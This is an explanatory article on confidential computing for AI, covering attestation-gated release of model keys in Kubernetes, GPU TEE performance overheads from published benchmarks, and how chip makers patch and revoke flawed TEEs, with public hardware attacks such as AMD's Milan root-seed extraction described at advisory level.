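Companies usually package AI servers as containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and its control plane decides which pods run on which machines. On an ordinary cluster, everyone trusts the control plane, which can read the cluster's stored secrets and gives each pod the identity it presents to a key broker. Whoever runs the control plane could give a malicious pod the speech server's identity and collect the model key. They could also start a second container beside the server, or open a shell inside the server's container with the command `kubectl exec`.

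Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* treats the control plane as untrusted because the infrastructure provider often runs it. The control plane still schedules and restarts pods, but it no longer determines who receives secrets.

Confidential Containers builds on Kata Containers, an older project that runs each pod in its own VM. Under Kata alone, the host downloads the container image and passes it to the VM, so the host can read it. Confidential Containers instead downloads and unpacks the image inside a confidential VM, according to its *Design Overview*. The project protects a pod rather than a single container because traffic between containers would otherwise leave the TEE. Protecting the whole server would add Kubernetes' node software to the TCB.

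The hardware measures the VM when it starts, before the container image arrives. The VM image is generic, so two pods with different programs can have the same launch measurement. A broker that checked only this measurement might give the speech model's key to somebody else's program.

A configuration file called init-data lets the broker require a particular container image. The file contains the broker's address and an agent policy, which lists the container images that may run and the commands that the host may send into the VM. As Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes, the host puts the file's hash in a field of the attestation report when it launches the VM. Software in the VM checks the file against that hash and stops the pod if they don't match. The broker can then require a particular agent policy, and through it a particular image.

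The agent policy has to be strict, and the software has to enforce it. Red Hat warns customers not to use the permissive default in production, and tells them at a minimum to block commands from administrators. Three flaws disclosed in 2026 let a hostile host get past the restrictions:

- The host could write files anywhere in a container's image, replace programs and extract data, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41326*. cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-41326* lists Kata 3.29.0 as the fix.
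- Two memory-management commands skipped the policy check in versions before 4.0.0, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026) records.
- Kata's tool for generating agent policies wrote rules that were too loose, so the host could place its own files over sensitive locations in the VM (Openwall (2026) published the advisory in August).

The first general release of NVIDIA's design for Confidential Containers, in May 2026, used Kata 3.29, according to the company's *Reference Implementations*. Kata 3.29 has the first fix but not the second. A machine running it would still produce a valid report, so the model owner has to remove that version's measurement from the approved list.

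C8s can protect either a pod or a whole server. Pods on a protected server can share a GPU, but they also share a kernel and have the same launch measurement. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that any pod could fetch another's secrets if nothing else distinguished them. C8s therefore adds evidence about each pod's program. Protecting pods separately avoids the shared kernel, but each pod then needs its own GPU and typically a few hundred megabytes of extra memory.

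### EnclaveX and keys for a single program

An administrator who opens a shell in a confidential VM is already inside the boundary that the hardware protects. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) try to protect the keys from such an administrator by releasing them to one program instead of the whole VM. SGX enclaves running under Gramine can receive keys in much the same way, because the hardware measures the individual program.

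EnclaveX uses Trustee to attest the VM and the GPU. A module in the VM's kernel then hashes the AI program and signs the hash. A second service checks the signed hash before sending the decryption keys to the program, which runs unmodified on SCONE, a runtime similar to Gramine. An administrator's shell receives no keys because it is not the approved program. The kernel also has memory dumping disabled to stop the administrator from copying the keys.

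The team tested the design on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H200 running Llama 3.1 8B. Over 100 runs, attesting the VM and the GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and attesting the program added about 0.015 seconds. The verifier ran on the same machine, so these times exclude network delays. The model generated text as fast as it did in a confidential VM without EnclaveX.

These results are better evidence of speed than of security. The server was a pre-production system whose reports Intel's library could not verify, so the team skipped that check. The team also skipped GPU measurements that Trustee did not recognize, and installed the kernel module's signing key by hand. To avoid slowing the model, the runtime does not encrypt the program's memory separately inside the VM. Only the kernel's restrictions therefore limit an administrator with a root shell, and a kernel flaw could expose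 the keys.

### Updates, restarts and storage

An update to the firmware, the VM's kernel or the GPU driver changes the evidence. A machine that restarts after the update gets no key unless someone has approved the new values, so the owner has to register them before the update and accept both versions during the changeover. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises keeping the old values in case an update has to be reversed. But as long as the policy accepts the old version, a hostile operator can reinstall it and exploit any flaw the update fixed.

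C8s lets a customer update programs without changing the VM's measurement. The VM's measured configuration contains the customer's public key, and the VM runs any container image the customer has signed. This saves work, but an old image with a security flaw still has a valid signature, so the customer needs another rule to exclude it.

A confidential VM loses its key pair when it stops, so it has to repeat the whole exchange each time it restarts. If the broker is unavailable, servers that already have the model can continue, but new ones cannot start. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the workload to fail in this case instead of starting without a check. C8s runs at least two copies of its broker. If all of them stop at once, they lose their signing key, and the operator has to attest and set up a new broker.

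An owner who suspects a leak can tell the broker to stop releasing the key. This prevents more machines from loading the model, but it does not remove the weights from machines already running it. Changing the key does not help against someone who has the old key and a copy of the old file.

Databases and fine-tuned weights must survive a restart, so the VM keeps them on an encrypted volume. An SGX enclave can seal data with a key tied to its processor, but Kubernetes may restart a pod on a different server, which could not unseal the data. To avoid this, the broker stores the volume's key and releases it to any machine that satisfies the policy. As with training checkpoints, encryption does not stop the storage operator from returning an older copy.

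### Who may edit the policy

Anyone who can change the release policy can get the decryption key. In Trustee, an administrator with the right private key can replace the policy with one that allows every request. If the bank or the cloud provider holds that private key, the speech company gains very little protection. The company should hold the private key itself and run the broker on a machine it controls or has attested.

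In C8s, the cluster's operator signs the list of approved programs, although the threat model otherwise treats operators as untrusted. A model owner who runs the separate key service can still refuse a request for a key. An owner who uploads plaintext weights for the platform to encrypt has to trust the platform from the start.

The C8s broker also lets outsiders read the current list and the previous one. An operator could approve a malicious program, use it, and then hide the entry from outsiders by publishing two harmless updates. Asad and colleagues leave a complete, append-only history to future work.

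### Training on several owners' data

Key release also lets organisations combine data that they are not allowed to show each other. Suppose three hospitals want to train a model to recognise a rare cancer. They agree on the training code, read it, and build it reproducibly so that each gets the same measurement. Each hospital encrypts its records with its own key and allows its broker to release that key only to the agreed code.

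The confidential VM then attests to all three brokers, decrypts the records in private memory and trains on them together. If one hospital changes the code to copy the others' records, the measurement changes and the other two brokers withhold their keys. Banks could use the same arrangement to train a fraud detector on their combined transactions.

The hospitals also have to agree on what may leave the VM. The code should keep patient data out of its logs and encrypt the finished model for the agreed recipients. It should also check the quality of the data, because no hospital's staff can look for errors in another's records. Collusion is harder to prevent. If two hospitals submit empty files, the model is trained only on the third hospital's records. The code can require a minimum number of records from each hospital, but it may not be able to detect invented ones.

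Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure, calls such an arrangement a "data clean room" and presents it as a possibility rather than a finished deployment. EnclaveX's tests used an already trained model, so they support the claim that key release is fast but do not cover joint training.

### What the trained model can reveal

A TEE hides the records during training, but the hospitals will use the model outside it. Models can memorize unusual training examples, and a rare cancer produces many of them. Someone who can query the model may be able to tell whether a particular patient was in the training data, or even recover part of a record. Asad and colleagues list reconstructing a dataset through repeated queries among the attacks that hardware does not address.

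Differential privacy limits how much the model can depend on any one patient. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one patient's records. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain patient is in the data. With ε = 1, seeing the model can raise this to at most 73 percent, whatever the attacker knows about the other patients. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 52.5 percent.

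The training code usually limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum before updating the weights. This typically gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a small probability of exceeding the privacy limit. If a patient has several scans, the code has to limit their combined effect, since limiting each scan's effect separately would protect the patient less.

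The noise makes the model less accurate, particularly for rare conditions with few examples, so not every project uses it. A TEE can reduce the amount of noise needed. If ten hospitals do not trust whoever combines their gradients, each may have to add enough noise to protect its own patients before sending its gradients. The combined noise is then √10, or about 3.2, times as large as one hospital's. Inside a TEE, the agreed code can add the noise once, after combining the gradients, and the measurement lets each hospital check that it does.

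## What confidential mode costs in speed

Once a key broker has released the keys, the model runs inside the TEE, and the protection slows it down. In published tests of confidential GPUs, the loss of speed ranged from under 1 percent to well over half. Most of that variation comes from the software and the workload, so a company can avoid much of the slowdown.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge*, from the confidential computing company Phala, measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8 percent of their normal speed. A test of the GPU's memory ran about 9 percent slower. The larger delays occur when data or instructions leave the chip.

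Data copied between the CPU and GPU must be encrypted and passed through bounce buffers. On the B300, this slowed a program's transfers to the GPU from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s. More CPU threads do not help. Asad and Grunseid found that 16 threads copied data to a B200 at about half the speed of one. Setting up the encryption also adds a fixed delay to small copies.

The CPU sends the GPU commands, each of which starts a short program. On the B200, confidential mode raised the time to send one command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

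Traffic between GPUs is the third source of delay. On four B200s, encrypted NVLink lost 11 to 18 percent of its bandwidth for direct copies, and a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Encryption may not be the main reason for the slower writes. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell, but also 9 to 13 on Hopper, which sends this data in plaintext. Verma and Drean, whose company, Tinfoil, sells private inference, attribute most of the delay to NVIDIA's closed firmware.

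### Paired runs on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid made the most detailed attempt to separate these slowdowns. Their company sells confidential inference, so it benefits from reporting small slowdowns, but they also report the configurations that performed badly.

Every test ran twice on one server with eight B200s, using the same disks and model files. Only the GPU's confidential setting and the type of virtual machine, ordinary or Intel TDX, changed. The machine was restarted before each run because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a state that slowed the next test. One early run without a restart showed a loss of 16 percent, when the true loss was 2 percent.

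| Workload | Software | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 on 4 GPUs | Patched SGLang | 1.5% less throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on 8 GPUs | Patched SGLang | 2.8% and 3.6% less in two sessions |
| Qwen2.5-72B on 1 GPU | Patched SGLang | Median 1.2% over ten mixes of prompt and answer length, worst 6.5% |
| Qwen3-8B on 1 GPU | Standard SGLang | 34 to 39% less |
| Training on 8 GPUs, 16-bit dense model | Megatron | 13% longer steps |
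| Training on 8 GPUs, mixture-of-experts model | Megatron | 11% longer steps |
| Training on 8 GPUs, 8-bit dense model | Megatron | 24% longer steps |

SGLang is a program for serving language models, and vLLM is its main open-source rival. Confidential mode did not increase power use, and it reserved only 700 MB of the B200's memory.

The paper divides the slowdown into two parts. The first is a delay for each command or copy between CPU and GPU, which is the same whether the GPU is working on one request or a hundred, so it matters less as the server gets busier. The second depends on how much encrypted data the GPUs exchange, and serving more users at once does not remove it.

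### The fixed delay, worked through

In one test, vLLM served Qwen3.5-9B on a single B200, processing eight requests at a time and generating one token per request in each step. Without protection, the server generated 1,772 tokens per second, so each eight-token step took about 4.5 milliseconds. In confidential mode, it generated 1,179 tokens per second, and each step took about 6.8 milliseconds.

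According to Asad and Grunseid, vLLM sends about 185 commands per step, and each takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode:

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

Adding the 2.2-millisecond delay to the original 4.5 milliseconds gives 6.7 milliseconds, close to the measured time. Each step takes about 50 percent longer, which reduces throughput by a third. If a larger batch made each step last 15 milliseconds without confidential mode, the same delay would add only about 15 percent.

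A CUDA graph removes most of these commands because the software records a fixed sequence of GPU operations once, then replays it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with an artificial model that needed 181 commands per step. When the CPU sent them one by one, confidential mode lengthened the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. With all the operations in one graph, the step grew only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. vLLM gets only part of this benefit because it splits its graph at every attention layer, leaving about 185 commands.

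Waiting for copies can slow inference even more. After each step, the serving software copies the newly generated tokens from the GPU to the CPU. On an ordinary GPU, it runs this copy in the background while preparing the next step. In confidential mode, it has to wait for the copy to finish, so the next step starts late and the GPU sits idle. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, GPU utilization fell from 74 to 57 percent and throughput fell by 39 percent.

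The fix is to move the copy to a separate CPU thread, which waits while the main thread prepares the next step. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without confidential mode. Results from the Nemotron model support their explanation. Its design rules out preparing the next step early, so confidential mode had no overlap to remove and slowed the model by only about 2 percent, even without the fix.

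*The Serialized Bridge* found a simpler fix for vLLM, which is to turn off the overlap. On a B300 serving 128 requests, this raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. With the overlap off in both modes, the time per token differed by only 0.36 milliseconds, too little to include a 2.2-millisecond delay from commands. A busy GPU probably gives the CPU time to send commands in advance, so Asad and Grunseid's calculation applies mainly to lightly loaded servers.

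Some common optimizations backfire in confidential mode. Programmers usually speed up copies by pinning memory, which fixes it in place so that the GPU can read it directly. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode cut the speed of pinned copies on a B300 from 55.7 GB/s to 4–11 GB/s, while ordinary copies ran at 15 GB/s. They also tested speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. This requires more exchanges between the CPU and GPU, and it raised confidential mode's overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26 percent to as much as 70 percent.

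### Splitting the model and the length of the answer

Tensor parallelism is slow in confidential mode because the GPUs wait for all-reduces in every layer. With expert parallelism, they exchange less data and wait for each other less.

Asad and Grunseid measured the speed loss from confidential mode with prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For MiniMax-M2.7, with its attention layers split across GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0 to 14.5 percent as prompts got longer. For Qwen3.5-397B, with its experts spread across GPUs and attention not split, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent. The two runs used different models and numbers of GPUs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of splitting attention.

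Verma and Drean's test is cleaner because they changed only the number of GPUs running the same model, Kimi K2.6. With one request at a time, confidential mode kept 59 percent of normal throughput on four GPUs but only 46 percent on eight. A company with eight GPUs may therefore do better by running two copies of a model on four GPUs each, if the model fits on four.

Short answers suffer most. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost the following share of its throughput:

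| Length of answer in tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

The model processes the whole prompt at once, so the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data and must wait for it. While generating the answer, they exchange little data per token, and the transfer mostly overlaps with reading the weights from memory. A long answer spreads the initial delay over more tokens. The last figure in the table is probably too low, since it comes from a single run and repeated runs of the same setting gave about 3 percent. A service that sorts documents into categories will probably still lose much more speed than one that writes long reports.

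### Training

Training involves more traffic between GPUs than serving does, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to that traffic. Their headline range of 10 to 13 percent leaves out the 8-bit run. They explain that run by saying that 8-bit arithmetic shortens each step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But in their own timings, the 8-bit step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one even without protection.

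Verma and Drean measured larger losses when fine-tuning models on eight GPUs. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 18 percent on H200s and 21 percent on B300s when they updated all the weights, using a different model on each. The loss was 30 to 32 percent with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less computation per step but needs much of the same coordination.

These figures are far better than earlier ones. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a design without hardware encryption on NVLink, so the GPUs had to encrypt every exchange of gradients themselves. On four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending gradients in larger batches reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times.

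### Why the published figures disagree

In an early benchmark of confidential GPUs, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found an overhead of under 7 percent for typical use. Later studies of the H100 got different results. *Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, ran Llama 2 7B on a GPU rented from Azure. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Park and Thans (2026) compared vLLM with SGLang in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*. NVIDIA published its own Blackwell results in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

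| Source | Set-up | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, vLLM | 4 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 with Intel TDX | 10 to 17% |
| Park and Thans | vLLM | 1 to 13% |
| Park and Thans | SGLang | 3 to 66% |
| NVIDIA | B300, patched SGLang | 1.0 to 7.5% |
| *The Serialized Bridge* | B300, vLLM | 1 to 28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, vLLM, 1 to 128 requests | 30 to 57% |

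Part of the disagreement comes from how the slowdown is calculated. Wang and colleagues report that throughput drops by up to 21.1 percent, but they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed. The usual method divides by the speed without confidential mode, which makes the drop from 993.8 to 820.3 tokens per second 17.5 percent. The table uses the usual method for their results.

The version of the serving software matters more. SGLang did much worse than vLLM in Park and Thans's study, published in March 2026. By June, Verma and Drean were using a version of SGLang that NVIDIA had optimized for confidential mode, and it did better than vLLM. They also report overheads as low as about 1 percent with NVIDIA's own serving software, TensorRT-LLM. A benchmark of an unpatched program is a poor guide to what the hardware can do, although it shows the performance a customer who installs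 that program will get.

Faster GPUs also lose a larger percentage of their speed, because they shorten the computation but not the delays around it. In *The Serialized Bridge*, a workload that lost about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000 lost about 26 percent on the much faster B300, though the two machines ran different versions of vLLM. This effect may explain some of the low figures for the H100.

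The slowdown also depends on traffic. On the B300, a server receiving just over one request per second lost only 1.1 percent, since it had spare time to absorb the delays. Near full load, the slowdown can be much larger. When Wang and colleagues kept 32 requests running on Qwen3-30B, users typically waited 20.8 seconds for the first token in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because the protected server had reached its limit. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity on similar H100 systems.

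In NVIDIA's tests, confidential mode reduced performance by nearly 4 percent on average. Only two of the 14 settings reached the 98 percent of normal performance claimed in NVIDIA's headline. The tests used patched software and a large model, both of which favour confidential mode. The results broadly agree with Asad and Grunseid's, so a single-digit percentage loss seems realistic for a busy, well-configured Blackwell server. A company that installs standard vLLM should plan for a considerably larger loss until it has measured its own workload.

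### Llama 2 on CPUs

The ETH Zurich team also ran Llama 2 without a GPU, on Intel processors with AMX, a built-in unit for matrix arithmetic. On a single processor, SGX reduced throughput by about 5 to 6 percent and TDX by 6 to 11 percent, compared with the same machine without virtualization. Virtualization itself accounted for 2 to 5 percentage points of the TDX reduction, and memory encryption accounted for a major part of the rest.

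Results were much worse when the model was spread over two processors, each with its own memory. TDX then lost 12 to 24 percent, and SGX's overhead reached 230 percent. Encrypting traffic between the processors contributed to the slowdown, but the bigger problem for SGX was software that ignored which memory was close to which processor. The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, needed both processors and no longer met the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token, roughly human reading speed.

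### Costs that throughput figures miss

Benchmarks usually start after the model has loaded, so they leave out loading time. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, onto a confidential B300. A loader that sent the weights through eight parallel channels, set up in advance, took 8.4 seconds. The paper calls this a 34-fold slowdown, but both runs were in confidential mode, so the comparison shows how poorly the default loader works in that mode, not how much the mode itself slows loading.

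Loading matters most to services that keep switching models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues swapped several models in and out of one H100 and found throughput 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode. Moving the KV cache between GPU and CPU memory causes a similar slowdown. *PipeLLM* (2024) measured losses of 33 to 53 percent from these transfers, and reduced the overhead to under 20 percent by predicting which data the GPU would need and encrypting it early.

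Starting a machine also takes longer. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) reports that a confidential VM took 8.3 seconds to boot, against 3.7 for an ordinary one. Attestation adds to the delay. Schambach and colleagues measured just over a second with a verifier on the same machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), which used a separate attestation service and also measured the model file, reports 8.3 seconds for the platform and 15.6 for the model. These delays matter little for a server that runs for weeks, but they make it harder to add machines when demand rises suddenly.

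Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, which engineers would use to find a slowdown. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) had to use NVIDIA's development mode to study confidential mode in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. Asad and Grunseid turned on a debug mode to trace individual commands, but this slowed the GPU, so they measured throughput in separate runs. On a production server, engineers can still profile the CPU and time whole requests.

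When throughput falls, the cost per token rises by a larger percentage. If a GPU costs the same per hour but loses a fraction x of its throughput, each token costs 1/(1 − x) times as much. A 3 percent loss therefore adds about 3 percent to the cost per token, but a 39 percent loss adds 64 percent. Any surcharge for a confidential machine is extra.

For small jobs, a CPU can be cheaper than a GPU. The ETH Zurich team used Google Cloud's prices for spare CPU capacity to calculate that generating a million tokens with Llama 2 7B cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as on a CPU with TDX. The difference disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU. With four simultaneous requests, doubling the prompt length made the GPU cheaper.

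## Patches, revocation and dependence on chip makers

When a TEE has a flaw, the customer depends on the server's operator to install the fix, even though the TEE is meant to protect the customer's data from that operator. A hostile operator might choose not to install it. TCB recovery addresses this by giving patched machines new attestation credentials that unpatched machines cannot produce.

### How a fix reaches a server

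A typical recovery goes as follows:

1. Researchers report a flaw to the chip maker and agree to keep it secret until a set date.
2. The chip maker writes and signs new microcode or firmware, usually with a higher security version number.
3. Server makers build the new code into a BIOS update for each of their motherboards.
4. Cloud companies install the update and restart their servers.
5. The patched processors sign attestation reports with credentials for the new version.
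6. Customers raise the minimum version in their verifiers' policies.

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* says all relevant parties must deploy the updates. A cloud company can sometimes skip the BIOS update, because an operating system can load microcode as it starts. But AMD warns that some microcode will not load until the BIOS has been updated.

Customers may also have to apply fixes themselves. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that users of Google's virtual machines on AMD's Turin processors had to patch their operating systems, then stop and restart the machines.

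### How AMD ties a key to a version

In AMD's first SEV processors, the signing key was the same for every firmware version. An attacker could install old firmware, exploit a flaw to steal the key and sign reports listing the newest version. SEV-SNP makes the key depend on the firmware version.

Each processor stores a secret 256-bit root seed in fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but not restore. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the security co-processor's boot ROM, whose code nobody can change, hashes the seed repeatedly:

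s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version 9 receives s₉, which it can hash to get s₈, but it cannot reverse the hash to get s₁₀. The chip builds a chain like this for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode, in that order, starting each later chain from the result of the previous one. The signing key comes from the final value.

Someone who breaks into version 9 can forge reports for version 9 and earlier, but a verifier that requires version 10 will reject them. The verifier downloads AMD's certificate for the particular chip and set of version numbers.

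The key that signs attestation reports changes when a firmware version number changes, so a fix replaces the old key only if AMD raises a version number with it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the co-processor. A bit in the attestation report shows whether a server has the fix, but on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, the bootloader's version number stayed the same. If the other version numbers also stayed the same, so did the signing key, and an attacker who had exploited the flaw could sign a report that falsely showed the fix. AMD says the attack requires physical access and is outside its threat model, but it released a fix.

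### How Intel publishes a machine's status

Intel issues certificates that depend on a machine's patch level and publishes signed data that rates each level. According to Intel, the rating shows whether a machine is current, out of date, or current but poorly configured. A fully patched machine may therefore not be rated "UpToDate", for example because hyperthreading is on.

The ratings follow two schedules. A verifier that requests "early" data gets new requirements 12 months before one that requests "standard" data, which is Intel's default. A verifier with default settings may therefore keep accepting a machine for a year after it becomes out of date under the early data. The delay gives operators time to patch, but it also lets a hostile operator exploit a known flaw. A model owner releasing valuable weights should request the early data.

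Intel advises customers of its verifier service to check a machine's status, the date of its patch level and any relevant security advisories. For example, a customer could accept an out-of-date machine for 30 days unless an advisory describes a flaw that exposes memory.

### How long fixes take

| Flaw in AMD processors | Microcode or SEV firmware | Platform firmware for server makers | Public disclosure |
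|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | 14 July 2025 | 30 June to 15 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| Code execution on the co-processor | Not listed separately | 10 November to 15 December 2025 | 11 August 2026 |
| Skyfall | 12 August 2026 | Planned for November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Mior | 12 August 2026 | Planned for December 2026 | November 2026 |

The dates for platform firmware are when AMD delivers the code to server makers. Each maker then needs time to prepare a BIOS update, and cloud companies need time to install it. Fixes for embedded processors often take longer. The first StackWarp fixes for these processors came on 31 October 2025, and some of their platform firmware followed in February 2026.

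AMD told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025 (*New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*), but customers had no public reason to require them until January 2026. AMD added the minimum version numbers for attestation to its bulletin on 27 February 2026, six weeks after first publishing it.

A year later, some systems still had no fix through their usual software updates. In November 2026, Debian's *CVE-2025-29943* still listed the microcode packages as vulnerable in two stable releases of Debian, a popular version of Linux. A small hosting company that relied on those packages would have had to get the fix from a BIOS update.

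The Mior attack became public before AMD was due to release the platform firmware in December. According to The Hacker News, AMD told customers to get the BIOS update from their server maker, which could not yet have received that firmware.

A fix can also be incomplete. *SKYFALL* exploits gaps in AMD's patches for a group of attacks disclosed in July 2025. A machine could have accurately reported that it had those patches and still leaked data. In November 2026, Kovacs counted more than 200 vulnerabilities across Intel's and AMD's products, some of them still unpatched.

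### Refusing a machine or losing service

Once a customer raises the minimum version, the key broker refuses every server without the patch. Unpatched servers that already have the model key keep running, but they cannot get the key again after a restart. If the cloud company has patched only 60 of a customer's 100 servers, the other 40 will be unable to run the model once they restart. A customer who waits until all 100 are patched before raising the minimum keeps the service running but gives an attacker more time.

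Errors in the verification data can have the same effect as a missing patch. In *Azure THIM has expired*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Curtis (2025) reported that his company could not start its services because Azure's cache was serving expired Intel data from 2023. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a notice on Intel's forum, Scott_R_Intel acknowledged that Intel's early data required some machines to get microcode through a BIOS update when loading it from the operating system should have been enough.

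Microsoft lets Azure customers who use SGX choose which patch level to enforce, so they can move to a new one at their own pace. How quickly they should move depends on what they could lose. A service handling routine documents might accept unpatched servers for a short grace period, but an AI lab cannot recall stolen model weights, so it should keep spare servers that already have the patch and refuse any that don't.

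### Revoking a stolen key

Requiring a newer version does not help if an attacker steals a key from a fully patched machine, as the TEE.fail researchers did. The chip maker then has to revoke that machine's certificate. The researchers had set up a bot that signed fake reports with a genuine Intel key. Their attack became public on 28 October 2025, and Intel told verifiers to download a revocation list issued after 9 November. A verifier with an older list would still accept the bot's reports.

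Intel forbids production systems from requesting new verification data for each check, so they have to store a copy. This makes some delay in revocation unavoidable, and its length depends on how often each customer or cloud company refreshes the copy.

### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

Revoking one key helps even less when any owner of a certain chip model can extract their chip's root seed. In May 2026, AMD published a bulletin on the first half of such an attack. Shen and Qin's full attack works on AMD's Milan processors and uses only software.

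In the first stage, called MilanLaunchy, the host runs its own code on the security co-processor. Milan's boot ROM checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but does not check the decrypted result, so an attacker who tampers with the decryption key can change what the co-processor executes. AMD's later firmware avoids the problem, but Milan still accepts the old firmware, and AMD cannot change the ROM.

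This stage alone cannot pass a strict verifier, because old firmware receives only the key for its own low version. The second stage, BadFuse, removes that limit. The chip stops software from reading the seed's fuses after start-up, but not from burning more of them. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. One replaces the public key that the chip uses to check firmware, so that the attacker can sign firmware with version number 255, which receives the root seed before any hashing. The other deduces the seed bit by bit by checking whether trying to burn each fuse changes the signing key.

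With the root seed, an attacker can compute the keys for all versions, including ones AMD has not released yet. The attacker can then use any computer to sign a report stating that the Milan server has the latest firmware, the expected software and debugging off. The signature is valid, so a verifier cannot tell that the report is false. If the verifier accepts any genuine Milan chip, the attacker can buy one and use its root seed.

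The attacker needs control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which SEV-SNP's threat model assumes an attacker may have. Earlier researchers had extracted the same seed by disturbing the chip's voltage, but they needed physical access.

Shen and Qin tested an EPYC 7413. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), the first stage, MilanLaunchy, affects the EPYC 7003 series, its embedded version and the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors. The Threadrippers lack the attestation key that BadFuse targets, but an attacker could still use MilanLaunchy to plant malicious firmware before a machine reaches its buyer. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors block MilanLaunchy by checking a hash of the decrypted firmware.

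AMD calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses an already disclosed flaw. That reply doesn't address the main problem, which is that BadFuse breaks the chain of keys that the 2021 mitigation relied on to expose a host that had gone back to old firmware. A customer who distrusts the operator should no longer accept Milan processors for secret data, whatever version they report.

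### What customers cannot decide for themselves

AMD designed the Milan chip, certified its keys and decided that BadFuse needed no fix. Customers can refuse to use the chip, but they cannot repair it or run a different boot ROM. They depend on Intel and NVIDIA in much the same way.

The security company Fortanix points out that all attestation for SGX and TDX ultimately relies on one Intel root certificate, which also underlies the signed data on patch levels. Chip makers also judge how serious a flaw is. AMD rated StackWarp as low severity, and both AMD and Intel decline to provide fixes for interposer attacks.

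Chip makers also decide how long a server can be used for confidential computing. After a product's free updates end, Intel may offer more for a fee. Once all servicing has ended, Intel stops assessing the product for flaws, and from the next TCB recovery, machines that use it can no longer get a positive attestation result. This protects customers from hardware that Intel no longer checks, but a working server can become unusable for confidential computing on Intel's schedule.

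Theft of a chip maker's signing keys would do the most damage. A thief could use them to certify a key that never belonged to any chip. Revoking the root certificate in response would stop legitimate machines from passing attestation until they had new credentials.

A government could achieve the same by ordering the company to certify a false key or sign malicious firmware. No such order is publicly known, but one might come with a secrecy requirement. Intel offers an option not to store the root keys of a customer's machines, which leaves less for a thief or court to obtain, but Intel could still certify a new key.

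Hidden flaws are the best documented of these dangers. Google's engineers found several in TDX with Intel's help, and Google concluded that confidential computing needs to be combined with other security controls.

### Open designs, mixed vendors and proof of location

Open roots of trust would let outsiders inspect the part of a chip that holds its keys. Google and its partners launched OpenTitan, an open design for a complete security chip, in 2019. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022. Caliptra is an open block of circuitry and firmware that a company can build into its own processor to measure firmware and sign attestation evidence.

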